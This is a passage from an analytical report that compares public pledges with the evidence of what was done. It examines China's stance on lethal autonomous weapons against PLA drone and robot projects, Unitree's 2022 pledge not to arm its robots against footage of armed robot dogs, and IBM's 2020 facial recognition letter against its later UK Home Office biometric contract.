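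The advertisement is weak evidence of what the drone can do. Arms makers have reason to exaggerate, and Kania points out that nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether it is flying itself or being piloted remotely. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) that the armed drones China had exported so far were not fully autonomous. The best-known models, such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4, are mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. If that is also true of the Blowfish, Ziyan's marketing overstated the drone's autonomy. Even if the advertisement was accurate, it would not show a breach of the Chinese position, since a drone sold for targeted strikes is not indiscriminate.

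Baptista and Potkin (2025) carried out the widest search of public records for the Reuters report *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the tenders and patents showed the military trying to make drones that could recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. In one patent filing, Beihang University, known for military aviation research, described using a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms against other drones and light aircraft. In a November 2024 tender, the PLA sought robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives.

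Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built or whether anyone had fulfilled the order for the robot dogs, and it warned that patents do not necessarily indicate working technology. It also could not verify a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants, but not of what it has. Even a large collection of them would help little in judging whether China is keeping its word, because a government that meant to honour a ban limited to use would publish much the same tenders as one that did not.

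The review also drew on the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, for which Sunny Cheung analysed several hundred tenders issued on the PLA's procurement network over six months of 2025. Reuters could not verify all of these tenders. Both searches relied on the PLA's notices, so their agreement should carry less weight than agreement between independent sources.

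In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation publicly demonstrated the full operating cycle of Atlas, a swarm system in which one operator directed up to 96 drones. The company claimed that the drones could, on their own, tell targets apart, divide up tasks and strike with precision. One person could hardly check each drone's target in a fast attack, so human control of Atlas probably means supervising the swarm and being able to stop it.

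The same month, state television showed a "robot wolf", a four-legged machine said to identify targets and aim by itself while a human decides whether to strike. Its maker has links to Unitree, a robot company that pledged in 2022 not to arm its products. Footage is better evidence than a patent that a machine exists, but broadcasters choose what to film, and viewers could not tell whether the robot could have fired without a human order.

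### The case that China is deliberately ambiguous

Kania argued in 2018 that China might be keeping its legal position vague so that it could develop autonomous weapons while sounding sympathetic to those who wanted a ban. Proposing to prohibit only the most extreme weapons would win China credit with campaigners and implicitly legitimise everything else. It would also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence over weapons policy. PLA doctrine includes "legal warfare", the use of law to constrain and discredit an adversary while keeping one's own freedom of action. Kania saw a precedent in cyberspace, where China denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while continuing to build its own offensive forces.

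China's conduct since then gives the argument some further support. Mako noted in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the five-part test remained unchanged through 2025 and excluded many of the systems China was developing. The condition that circumstances must be "ripe" lets China postpone a treaty indefinitely, because China helps decide when they are. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review the legality of new weapons, but outsiders can see very little of the process. The PLA also has no known public equivalent of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which regulates the development and use of autonomous weapons.

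This evidence is circumstantial. No document or official has revealed why China chose its definition, and other major powers are similarly secretive about the weapons they are building. The strongest evidence may be China's reversal in April 2018, when it dropped its support for a protocol in a written paper, then restated that support in a spoken statement within days. That could have been a tactic, but it could also have been poor coordination between the people who drafted the paper and the people who spoke.

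### The case that China has been consistent

China's record looks much less contradictory in the original papers. In 2016 it already asked for rules on use, modelled on a protocol that does not restrict development. It published the five traits before its delegation called for a ban in 2018, and has not changed their scope since. In the 2022 paper it openly argued that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence capabilities. Anyone who took the 2018 announcement as a promise not to build autonomous weapons had missed that the ban would cover only the use of weapons that fit China's definition, much as readers of the headlines about IBM missed the words "general purpose".

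The industrial evidence mostly fits this position too. A human controls the robot wolf's strikes, Atlas has an operator, and the drones that China exports in large numbers have remote pilots. The PLA also plausibly has its own reason to want human control, whatever China's diplomats say. Kania described a centralised command culture that hesitates to trust its own officers with more discretion, let alone machines, and thought it unlikely that such an army would deploy fully autonomous weapons. China took one chatbot offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. A government that sensitive to a chatbot's remarks would presumably worry about an armed robot that learned things its makers had not expected.

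This defence is weak because it is easy to be consistent with a position that forbids almost nothing. It also leaves out China's statements about development. Li's 2021 call for restraint was not limited to use, and in the 2022 paper China wrote that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". The two dozen drone documents do not look like restraint. But China addressed these appeals to all countries and set no threshold, and it could answer that restraint means developing weapons carefully and under human control.

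Going by the wording of China's position, the stronger argument is that its arms development is consistent with it. The public record shows a large, visible loophole but no broken pledge. It doesn't show whether China left the loophole to mislead people, because the same tenders, drones and displays would appear either way. China's behaviour in negotiations could reveal more, particularly how it responds when other states propose a broader definition.

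### The United States and Russia

The United States and Russia have declared less restraint than China, so their weapons programs have less to contradict. In 2018 both rejected a ban, as did Israel, France and Britain, and in November 2025 both voted against the resolution on which China abstained. The US directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That is much broader than China's five-part definition, but the directive governs how American forces develop and use such weapons and does not renounce them. The US military's plan to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025 was therefore consistent with its stated policy.

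Russia was equally frank at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons had big advantages, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to choose how.

Comparing declarations with industrial activity therefore turns up more apparent gaps for China than for Russia or the United States, even where all three are working on similar weapons. The comparison measures only how far an actor departs from its own declarations, so it finds no gap for an actor that has promised nothing.

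### The Geneva conference and what outsiders can now check

On 4 September 2026 in Geneva, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. The report included an agreed characterisation of these weapons. The group's draft from the previous December, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets. This description did not require the weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

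Before the group adopted the text, its chair explained how to read it, and the United Nations published an automatic transcript of the remarks. The chair said the characterisation depends on what a weapon "is capable of", regardless of its purpose or main function. The chair also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that the attackers have picked out themselves and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Restricting a weapon to a class of targets does not take it outside the characterisation.

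The two tests give different results for the weapons described above, assuming that makers and broadcasters described them accurately.

| Weapon | China's five traits | The expert group's capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong II and CH-4 | Outside, because a remote pilot controls them | Probably outside |
| Robot wolf | Outside, because a human decides on the strike | Outside only if it cannot fire without that decision |
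| Blowfish A2 | Outside, because Ziyan sold it for targeted strikes | Inside if it chooses its own targets |
| Atlas swarm | Outside, because it has an operator and distinguishes targets | Probably inside if it can strike without approval for each target |

China welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting a week later, but this does not prove much about its intentions because the text creates no obligations. In October 2025, China had said that states must agree on a working characterisation and on the scope of regulation before negotiating a binding instrument. States have now agreed on the characterisation but not the scope, so China can no longer give the lack of a characterisation as a reason to wait.

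The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, ended without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. A bloc of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for one, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating it. The conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to prevent it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

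*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of bargaining. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

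Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text and does not mention China. Their opposition was convenient for China because China's willingness to sign a treaty remains untested as long as other states block one.

The conference gave states no new duty to declare what they are building or to admit inspectors, and the characterisation remains a working text. The characterisation does give outsiders a common standard for judging manufacturers' claims. If a brochure says that a drone picks its own targets, that is evidence under the expert group's reading that the drone is a lethal autonomous weapon, whereas under China's five traits it helps show that the drone is permitted. Companies may respond by making more modest claims in their brochures.

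The emphasis on capability also creates a difficulty, because autonomy can be a setting. A senior missile designer at a Chinese state arms company predicted that commanders would be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time or fire them and forget them. The same missile would then be under human control or not depending on the mode, and an inspector would need its software, not just a photograph, to find out. Turkey joined the consensus in September but put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

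Outsiders will be able to check China's diplomatic position more easily than its weapons. When the expert group finishes in 2028, it is due to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. China will then have to support one, oppose one or explain which of its conditions has not yet been met.

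## Unitree and the 2022 pledge not to arm robots

Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, is one of the world's biggest makers of robot dogs. In October 2022, it and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their robots. Chinese state media have since shown Unitree's robot dogs carrying and firing rifles. Unitree says other people added the weapons. Outsiders therefore need to find out who armed the robots and whether Unitree helped, but most of the public evidence doesn't show either.

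### What the six companies promised

The other signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. People had been posting videos of guns strapped to commercial robots, including some made by companies that signed, as Crowe reported in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (2022).

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies pledged without qualification not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help anyone else do so. They also pledged to "carefully review" customers' intended uses, but only "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponization. They did not explain what a review should involve or appoint anyone to check that they kept the pledge.

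The words "when possible" matter for a company like Unitree, which sells directly and through distributors, online and offline. In 2025 it sold more than 18,000 robot dogs and 5,500 humanoid robots, and it ended the year with 516 employees. Nobody could expect it to investigate every hobbyist who buys a $1,600 robot dog, but it could more easily have looked into a university that orders through a public tender.

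The companies wrote in the letter that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. This sentence does not loosen the promise about their own robots. Although it looks like an exemption for armies, the more natural reading is that the companies did not want to criticise weapons already in use.

Whether Unitree kept that promise depends partly on the difference between "support" and "enable". Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, quotes the pledge as a promise not to weaponize robots "or enable others to do so". In the letter, the companies promised not to "support" others, and used "enable" only when urging the rest of the industry to make similar pledges. Selling an ordinary robot to someone who later arms it may enable that person, but it is hard to call it support unless the seller knew. The words "general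 purpose", a possible loophole in IBM's pledge on face recognition, do not exempt Unitree, because it describes its products to investors as general-purpose robots.

Unitree's terms for buyers are looser than its pledge. They do not explicitly forbid mounting guns, though one line would have been enough to do so. Unitree requires users of its robot dogs to promise not to use them for terrorism, for weapons of mass destruction or for "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". A Chinese officer could accept this in good conscience, since armies do not usually see their own drills as a threat to national security. The terms also forbid unauthorised modification, but the only stated consequence is that Unitree will not pay for the damage.

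### Armed robots on film

In May 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV showed Unitree's B1 robot dogs in a joint exercise of the Chinese and Cambodian armed forces that simulated an urban assault. One B1 fired an assault rifle mounted on its back. A Chinese soldier told CCTV that the robot could replace people in reconnaissance and in striking targets. Members of the US Congress soon wanted the US military to examine the threat (Shane, 2024, *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*).

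In April 2025 China's military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot dog with an automatic rifle runs beside soldiers and hits a target. A close-up shows the logo of the Go2, the cheap model that Unitree sells to the public. That July a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of a military training exercise in which one Unitree dog carried a rifle and another fired a rocket across a sports field. State media credited students, teachers and a military training team, but not Unitree, with developing the demonstration. This is the only one of the three episodes in which the developers of the armed version have been publicly identified.

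The footage is good evidence that the PLA has Unitree robots and that people arm them, but not of Unitree's role, because these robots are cheap and common. By 2023 Unitree had more than 60% of the world market for four-legged robots by number sold, according to *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026), and Amazon sells its consumer models. A Chinese unit that wanted a robot dog for a film would probably have used a Unitree whether or not the company cooperated.

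Suppose, with invented numbers, that footage of the army using Unitree's robots had a 90% chance of appearing if Unitree was helping the army and a 70% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, so the footage would raise an initial 20% probability that Unitree was helping to 24%. More videos would add almost no evidence, since an army that has bought the robots can film them as often as it likes.

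Americans have armed Unitree robots too. In the autumn of 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 and tested firing it remotely. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters investigation, dates the exercise to September, while Kharon dates it to November. An American company has also offered a flame-throwing robot dog, which members of Congress later cited as an example of American firms reselling Unitree products. Nobody suggests that Unitree helped the Marines, so a photograph of an armed Unitree robot does not show that the company helped arm it. This largely applies to photographs of Chinese soldiers' robots as well, though Unitree is much closer to the Chinese state and could more easily have helped.

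YingYu Lin, who studies the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Kharon that the 2025 video marked "a moment of mutual understanding" between Unitree and the military. The visible logo is consistent with that reading, but a film crew that had bought the robot off the shelf would also have had no reason to cover it.

Some reports of armed Unitree robots may also be about a different machine. In August 2026, *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on Unitree's new AS2-W. According to the story's summary, an armed version had appeared in drills near Mongolia a few weeks earlier. The story may have confused the AS2-W with the robot wolf made by a state-owned arms group.

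### Who bought the robots

Unitree has said that it does not sell to China's military. Kharon searched procurement data from 2018 to May 2025 and could not establish how the PLA got the robots in its exercises, but it found at least eight university customers of Unitree that hold government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five customers are on American or Canadian export-control lists, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States listed in 2020 for seeking American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

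Kharon's customers pay it to find links of this kind, so it has a commercial reason to present them as serious. Its findings are still stronger evidence than opinion because other people can look up the records behind them, but those records are hard to interpret. The search begins more than four years before the 2022 pledge, and sales made before the pledge could not have broken it. A Chinese news outlet counted nearly 30 Chinese universities and institutes that bought Unitree products over five years, and by 2017 more than 150 universities had credentials for classified weapons research. Since the engineering schools that buy research robots are also the ones likely to do defence work, eight licensed customers might be about what any maker of such robots would have.

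The Unitree customer hardest to reconcile with the pledge is North University of China, long known for ordnance research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, the university gave the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". Kharon reads this as the robots' intended use. But the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites a notice of 12 December 2022 from the same university titled "Ordnance Science and Technology - First-Class Discipline Construction Project". If both sources describe the same purchase, as the dates suggest, "weapon science and technology" is probably the name of the academic discipline whose budget paid for the robots.

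The record is weaker than it sounds, though still troubling. A weapons department might mount a gun on a robot dog or use the dog to teach students how legged machines walk. Either way, the project's title would have given a seller who reviewed customers' intentions an obvious reason to ask about it. A distributor may have handled the order without telling Unitree who the buyer was, but the committee and Kharon both describe Unitree as the seller.

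Shanghai University's *上海大学人形与足式机器人平台的合同*, a contract for humanoid and legged robots, shows that Unitree itself was the seller and lists models and unit prices, such as 364,000 yuan for a B2 robot dog. To test the pledge, researchers would need similar contracts, dated after October 2022, for each of the eight licensed universities. Even a complete set would document only the sales to the universities. Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, bought $1.15 million of Unitree products in March 2025 and said they were for research and student training. Public records do not show where the robots went afterwards.

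The committee's letter, sent to the defence and commerce secretaries and the head of the telecoms regulator in May 2025, contains more serious allegations on weaker evidence. It cites sales to Beihang University and the Tianjin police, but the notices date from August and June 2021, before the pledge, and the title of the Beihang notice refers to force-feedback gloves. The most damaging claim is that Unitree signed a formal partnership in 2025 with Chongqing Jianshe, an arms manufacturer. Such a partnership could amount to supporting others in arming robots. The committee's sources for this claim are two Chinese web posts, one of which has the word "speculation" in its title.

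Kharon had every reason to report a direct link between Unitree and an arms maker, but in 2026 it described only an indirect one. That February, the Hangzhou data company Baweitong signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba Intelligent Technology, the arms group's subsidiary that makes the robot wolf. In March, Baweitong and Unitree released a robot dog for firefighting reconnaissance. Two companies can share a partner without exchanging anything, so this link hardly changes the probability that Unitree broke its pledge.

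### What Unitree told investors

On 20 March 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application to sell shares and published its prospectus. A prospectus is useful public evidence because a company must describe its business in detail and can face penalties for misleading investors. Sun read all 364 pages and found no reference to defence, the military or the PLA.

The May version of Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026) reports revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan for 2025, more than four times the previous year's. Over 40% of the company's revenue came from abroad. The company lists universities, research institutes and technology companies as its typical customers, and inspection, firefighting, public services, education and entertainment among the uses of its robots. It warns that the United States might put it on a list that restricts purchases or technology exports, but does not explain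 why in that passage. The overview and the risk factors do not mention military use.

Sun argues that "the absence is itself the evidence", because China's system turns commercial firms into military suppliers without requiring them to acknowledge it. That may describe the system fairly, but it is a poor inference about Unitree, because a robot maker would leave military business out of its prospectus whether it had none or was keeping it secret. Anyone who treats this silence as a sign of guilt also has to consider that listing army customers would plainly have been worse for the company. Some American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's denials over the aluminium tubes.

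The sales figures cannot rule out military customers. A hundred B2 robots at the price Shanghai University paid would have made up about 5% of Unitree's 2025 revenue from robot dogs, too little to stand out in the total. Research and education accounted for 73.6% of Unitree's revenue from humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2025, but that category would include sales to a university's weapons department.

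Unitree told investors in its prospectus that it had filed relatively few patents in order to protect its technical secrets. By the end of January 2026 it had 262 registered patents, including 20 Chinese invention patents. Finding no patent for a gun mount would therefore be very weak evidence that Unitree had not developed one.

### The Pentagon's list and the Reuters investigation

The US Defense Department keeps a list of companies it believes support China's military, known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. The department briefly listed Unitree in February 2026, according to Kharon. On 8 June it added Unitree again, along with the online retailer Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, as Stan reported in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (2026). The list then had 188 names. Being listed restricts a company's contracts with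 the department but is not a sanction.

The department called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Its officials may have secret evidence, but the list also includes a carmaker and an online shop, so a company clearly does not have to arm robots to be on it. The criteria include state support and links to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. A government document credits emergency state funding with saving Unitree in 2017, and its home city subsidises it heavily. In November 2025 a Chinese ministry made its founder, Wang Xingxing, a vice-chair of the national committee on standards for humanoid robots. Sun and Nye point out in *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration* that the other members include a defence conglomerate and universities that do military research. None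 of this amounts to arming a robot or helping someone else to do so.

The listing also adds less than it seems to, because it is not independent of the earlier evidence. The House committee had asked for the listing a year before, citing the exercise footage and the university sales, and Sun's account of the universities relies on Kharon. The committee, Kharon, Sun and the Pentagon mostly rely on the same videos and tender notices, so they are not four independent sources.

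In a Reuters investigation of 18 August 2026, Martina reported that Unitree's most successful robot dogs drew on research funded by the US military, and that Unitree had done nothing underhanded because the researchers had published their results openly. The investigation is not about the pledge, but one detail is relevant to it. In a master's thesis in 2016, the year Unitree was founded, Wang listed "defense, security, family and education" as possible uses of the work. Engineers often list every use they can think of, and Wang wrote this six years before signing the letter. The thesis shows only that the founder had thought about military customers, as anyone who builds a walking robot probably has.

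The US Army, like the Marines, showed interest in Unitree's robots. Martina found that in September 2023 the Army obtained a waiver from rules favouring American products so that it could buy two robot dogs, but could not establish whether the purchase went ahead.

Unitree has kept growing despite the listing and the investigation. Its shares began trading in Shanghai on 19 August, the same day its stand drew crowds at a robot fair in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *See Unitree's robots at WRC as it debuts on Shanghai market* (2026). In July the US telecoms regulator decided not to authorise new models of foreign-made advanced robots, but Unitree's existing models remain on sale there, as Ma explained in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (2026). In October the company released a video of a new humanoid, the H2-X, shielding a person from an attack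 and lifting the front of a car. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026) describes security and rescue work and mentions no weapon.

### Why Unitree may not be able to answer

In August 2025 Unitree stated that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. It still called itself a civilian company in its profile for the 2026 World Robot Conference (Unitree, 2026). It did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises, its dealings with the PLA and its sales to universities with military links, and it did not respond to Reuters.

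Chinese law makes Unitree's refusal to answer hard to interpret. In March 2025 China introduced rules restricting what people may say or publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the army's use of its robots, it could not disclose the details without breaking the law. The rules apply whether the details would incriminate the company or clear it. For example, if an army unit had bought its robots from a dealer, Unitree might not be allowed to name either.

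Unitree issued its general denial five months later despite the rules. The denial is very weak evidence, because Unitree would have issued it whether or not it was true. Because of the same rules, outsiders mostly see footage that the military and state media have chosen to release, so the number of armed robots on film is a poor guide to how many exist.

### Diversion or a broken pledge

If buyers armed the robots without Unitree's help, this is a case of diversion. Unitree broke its pledge if it armed them or supported those who did. Most of the evidence outsiders have collected would exist in either case.

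| Evidence | If buyers diverted the robots | If Unitree supported arming them | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Unitree robots in military videos | Likely | Likely | Found for 2024 and 2025 |
| Sales to universities with defence licences | Likely | Likely | Found, though not all the dates are public |
| Pentagon listing | Likely, given the state support | Likely | In force since June 2026 |
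| Unitree contract with an army unit or arms maker for robots to carry weapons | Very unlikely | Likely, but probably secret | None, apart from the weakly sourced Jianshe claim |
| Gun mount or firing software made by Unitree | Very unlikely | Likely | None reported |
| New robots, spare parts or repairs for a buyer that Unitree knows has armed them | Unlikely | Likely | Not established |

The last three kinds of evidence would separate the two explanations. A contract or a gun mount would be close to proof. Repairs and repeat orders would be less conclusive, but they are the most likely to turn up, because Chinese public bodies publish many of their purchases. They also matter more since the Cambodian exercise in May 2024. Before then, Unitree could say it did not know that anyone in the army was arming its robots. If it later sold to the same unit, or to the Chongqing college after its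 rocket demonstration, it would be selling to a customer whose intention to arm robots had already been shown on television.

On the present record, diversion better explains the armed robots. Sun, a critic of the company's role, largely agrees, writing that "Unitree isn't really lying", because the state brings the military to the firm through universities, subsidies and committees without needing its consent. The evidence against Unitree is stronger on its promise to review customers. The North University purchase came two months after the letter, under a project title that named weapons, and the company's terms of sale still do not forbid buyers to mount a gun. Unitree may have reviewed the order and accepted an assurance that the robots were for teaching. But it has published nothing about any review, and the words "when possible" in the pledge make it hard to prove that it should have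 done one.

Unitree could probably answer part of the question itself. If the Go2 in the April 2025 video has a serial number, the company should be able to trace the robot at least to its first buyer, which may have been a dealer, a university or the army. It is not publicly known whether Unitree has tried, and the 2025 rules might prevent it from publishing the answer.

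## IBM, Amazon and the 2020 promises on facial recognition

Outsiders cannot tell whether Unitree helped to arm its robots. The records on IBM are much better, because the British government published the contract's supplier, price and purpose. The dispute is about what IBM had promised. There is a similar dispute about Amazon, but the public evidence is thinner and comes mostly from a government list of AI uses. Both companies made their promises in June 2020, in the weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis.

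### What IBM promised

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made the promise in two sentences of a letter to Congress. He wrote that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." (Analysis software estimates traits such as age, sex or ethnicity from a face.) In the next sentence, he wrote that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any company's technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms" or purposes contrary to IBM's values.

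Neither sentence mentions the police. Krishna then called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" American police should use face recognition, and described AI as a powerful tool that can help keep citizens safe. IBM did not promise to stop research, and it did not define "general purpose".

Many people understood IBM's promise to be broader than its letter stated. The Verge reported in its headline that IBM would "no longer offer, develop, or research" the technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020). ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* notes that Axios reported a limit that is not in the letter, that IBM would continue to support existing clients.

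### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored image to check that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching compares a face with every image in a database and returns the most likely candidates, so that police can identify an unknown person. One-to-many matching is riskier partly because each search makes many comparisons, and any of them can produce a false match. Hypothetical software that wrongly matched two different people once in 100,000 comparisons would accept about one impostor in 100,000 in one-to-one checks, but would produce about 100 false matches in a single search of 10 million photographs.

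Shepardson (2020) reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* that IBM urged the US Commerce Department in September 2020 to restrict exports of one-to-many systems. An IBM vice president distinguished these systems, which could pick dissidents out of a crowd, from those that unlock an iPhone or let a passenger board an aeroplane. IBM considered one-to-many matching the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling and similar abuses.

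### The British contracts

Within about two months of the letter, Britain's Home Office gave IBM a £7 million contract for the National Law Enforcement Data Service, a planned single point of access to several police and government databases. IBM was to supply an interface through which police could search for matches using the Police National Database's own algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. The Home Office awarded the contract, an extension of an existing one, without a competition and gave little detail in the award notice.

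IBM had not promised not to sell face recognition to law enforcement, and the matching algorithm apparently belonged to the existing police database. Biometric Update's summary of the June letter did describe such a promise, which would make the deal look like a breach.

The later and larger contract left a longer trail. In 2018 the Home Office (2018) set out to buy a platform for matching fingerprints and other biometric data, and it separated the platform from the matching algorithms that would run on it. Fujitsu built that platform. Three years later the ministry began looking for a supplier to take it over. The Home Office's *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2021) invited companies to discuss "additional biometric functions" but did not mention faces. Faces appeared in the call for bids of 1 April 2022, in which the Home Office divided the work into five stages:

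1. The new supplier takes over the existing platform, which lets police compare marks left at crime scenes with fingerprints on file.
2. The supplier adds the other kinds of fingerprint search that police need, so that the Home Office can retire older software.
3. The immigration service's fingerprints and photographs move to the platform, which now gets a face algorithm. The Home Office called this stage "an enabler for Strategic Facial Matching for Law Enforcement".
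4. Records from the passport office, the settlement scheme for EU citizens and the new border system follow, using the same face algorithm.
5. The platform provides "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case".

The face algorithm is added two stages before the police use it. The fifth stage seems to add new users, and perhaps their photographs, rather than a new kind of software. An inspector who examined the platform after the fourth stage might therefore find that it already had everything needed for police face matching, even though the police were not yet using it.

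The Home Office received two bids and signed with IBM on 28 June 2023. IBM's name became public when the Home Office published the award on 21 July, nearly 16 months after the call for bids. In another notice a week later, the Home Office (2023) explained that the £54.7 million price covered a total of eight years, including all possible extensions. The first term ends in June 2028.

Reporters could find the contract without a leak. Trade publications covered the award that July, and Biometric Update's *UK awards $84.4M biometric platform tender to IBM* still had the uncorrected price in its headline. Wilding, writing for the British newsroom Liberty Investigates in partnership with The Verge, then compared the contract with the letter. Both documents were public, but they were published three years apart in different countries, and few people had reason to read them together.

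### IBM's defence and Amnesty's answer

IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told the reporters that IBM "no longer offers general purpose facial recognition" and that the platform "is not used in mass surveillance". The platform helped police and immigration officials identify suspects from a database of fingerprints and photographs. Mufti said it could not take in video, which a system typically needs to pick out faces in a crowd.

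The point about video is reasonable, since searching one photograph at a time is very different from scanning everyone who walks past a camera. But police could presumably take a face from security footage and search for it. Mufti's description also fits one-to-many matching, the kind of facial recognition IBM had singled out as dangerous in 2020.

Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that human rights law rules out every use of one-to-many matching. If that is right, IBM broke the second sentence of its promise, whatever the software is called. But this is a strong claim, because border and police agencies in dozens of countries use one-to-many matching. Britain's Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had breached privacy rights and equality law by using face recognition, but the force later resumed using it. IBM replied to the criticism only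 that its work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment", WRAL TechWire reported.

### One adjective

IBM declared that it no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition software. Without that qualifier, its contract to provide face recognition software to the Home Office would have looked like a broken pledge, so whether IBM kept its word depends on what "general purpose" means.

If "general purpose" means a standard product that any customer can buy, the phrase does not cover the Home Office platform. If it means software with many uses, the platform looks quite general, since the Home Office planned to use it for visas, asylum claims, passports, border control, bail, police vetting and identifying victims, according to UKAuthority. IBM also used the phrase in a policy paper, again without defining it. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics,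 and 'general purpose' fear* pointed out that defining it now might look like changing the promise after the fact.

This is a loophole, because the letter's wording does not clearly cover the contract. It is not diversion, because IBM itself is the contractor, and the letter set no condition that could have lapsed. IBM also did not openly withdraw the promise. TechSpot found from archived pages that IBM's web post of the letter disappeared in early 2022, but companies delete old posts for many reasons, and IBM reaffirmed the commitment in 2023.

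IBM may have had another defence, because its letter referred to "IBM" software. The award notice does not name the maker of the face algorithm, and the Home Office had earlier bought algorithms separately from its platform. If another company made the algorithm, IBM could argue that it was only running someone else's software. Mufti did not argue this in the published reply and relied instead on the word "general-purpose".

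It is unclear from later records whether IBM has delivered the police stage. The Home Office's *Strategic Facial Matching API and associated Services* (2024) describes a new national face-matching service for police, with a first version due that spring. Police also wanted officers to be able to search for a face from a smartphone. The notice does not name IBM, and the Home Office itself built and runs the gateway to the service.

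BlueLight Commercial's *National Framework for Live Facial Recognition Software* (2025) lists three approved suppliers for live scanning of crowds, and IBM is not one of them. IBM's absence fits the company's account of what it will not do, although a company that bid and lost would also be missing.

IBM does not appear to have announced any change to its 2020 commitment, but the rules for its customer are changing. On 4 November 2026 the British government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). These would govern how police use the technology, so they could make IBM's contract easier or harder to defend on human rights grounds without clarifying what IBM had promised.

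### Amazon's pause

On 10 June 2020, two days after IBM acted, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). Amazon said the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. On 18 May 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021), which described the pause as a halt to sales to "law enforcement".

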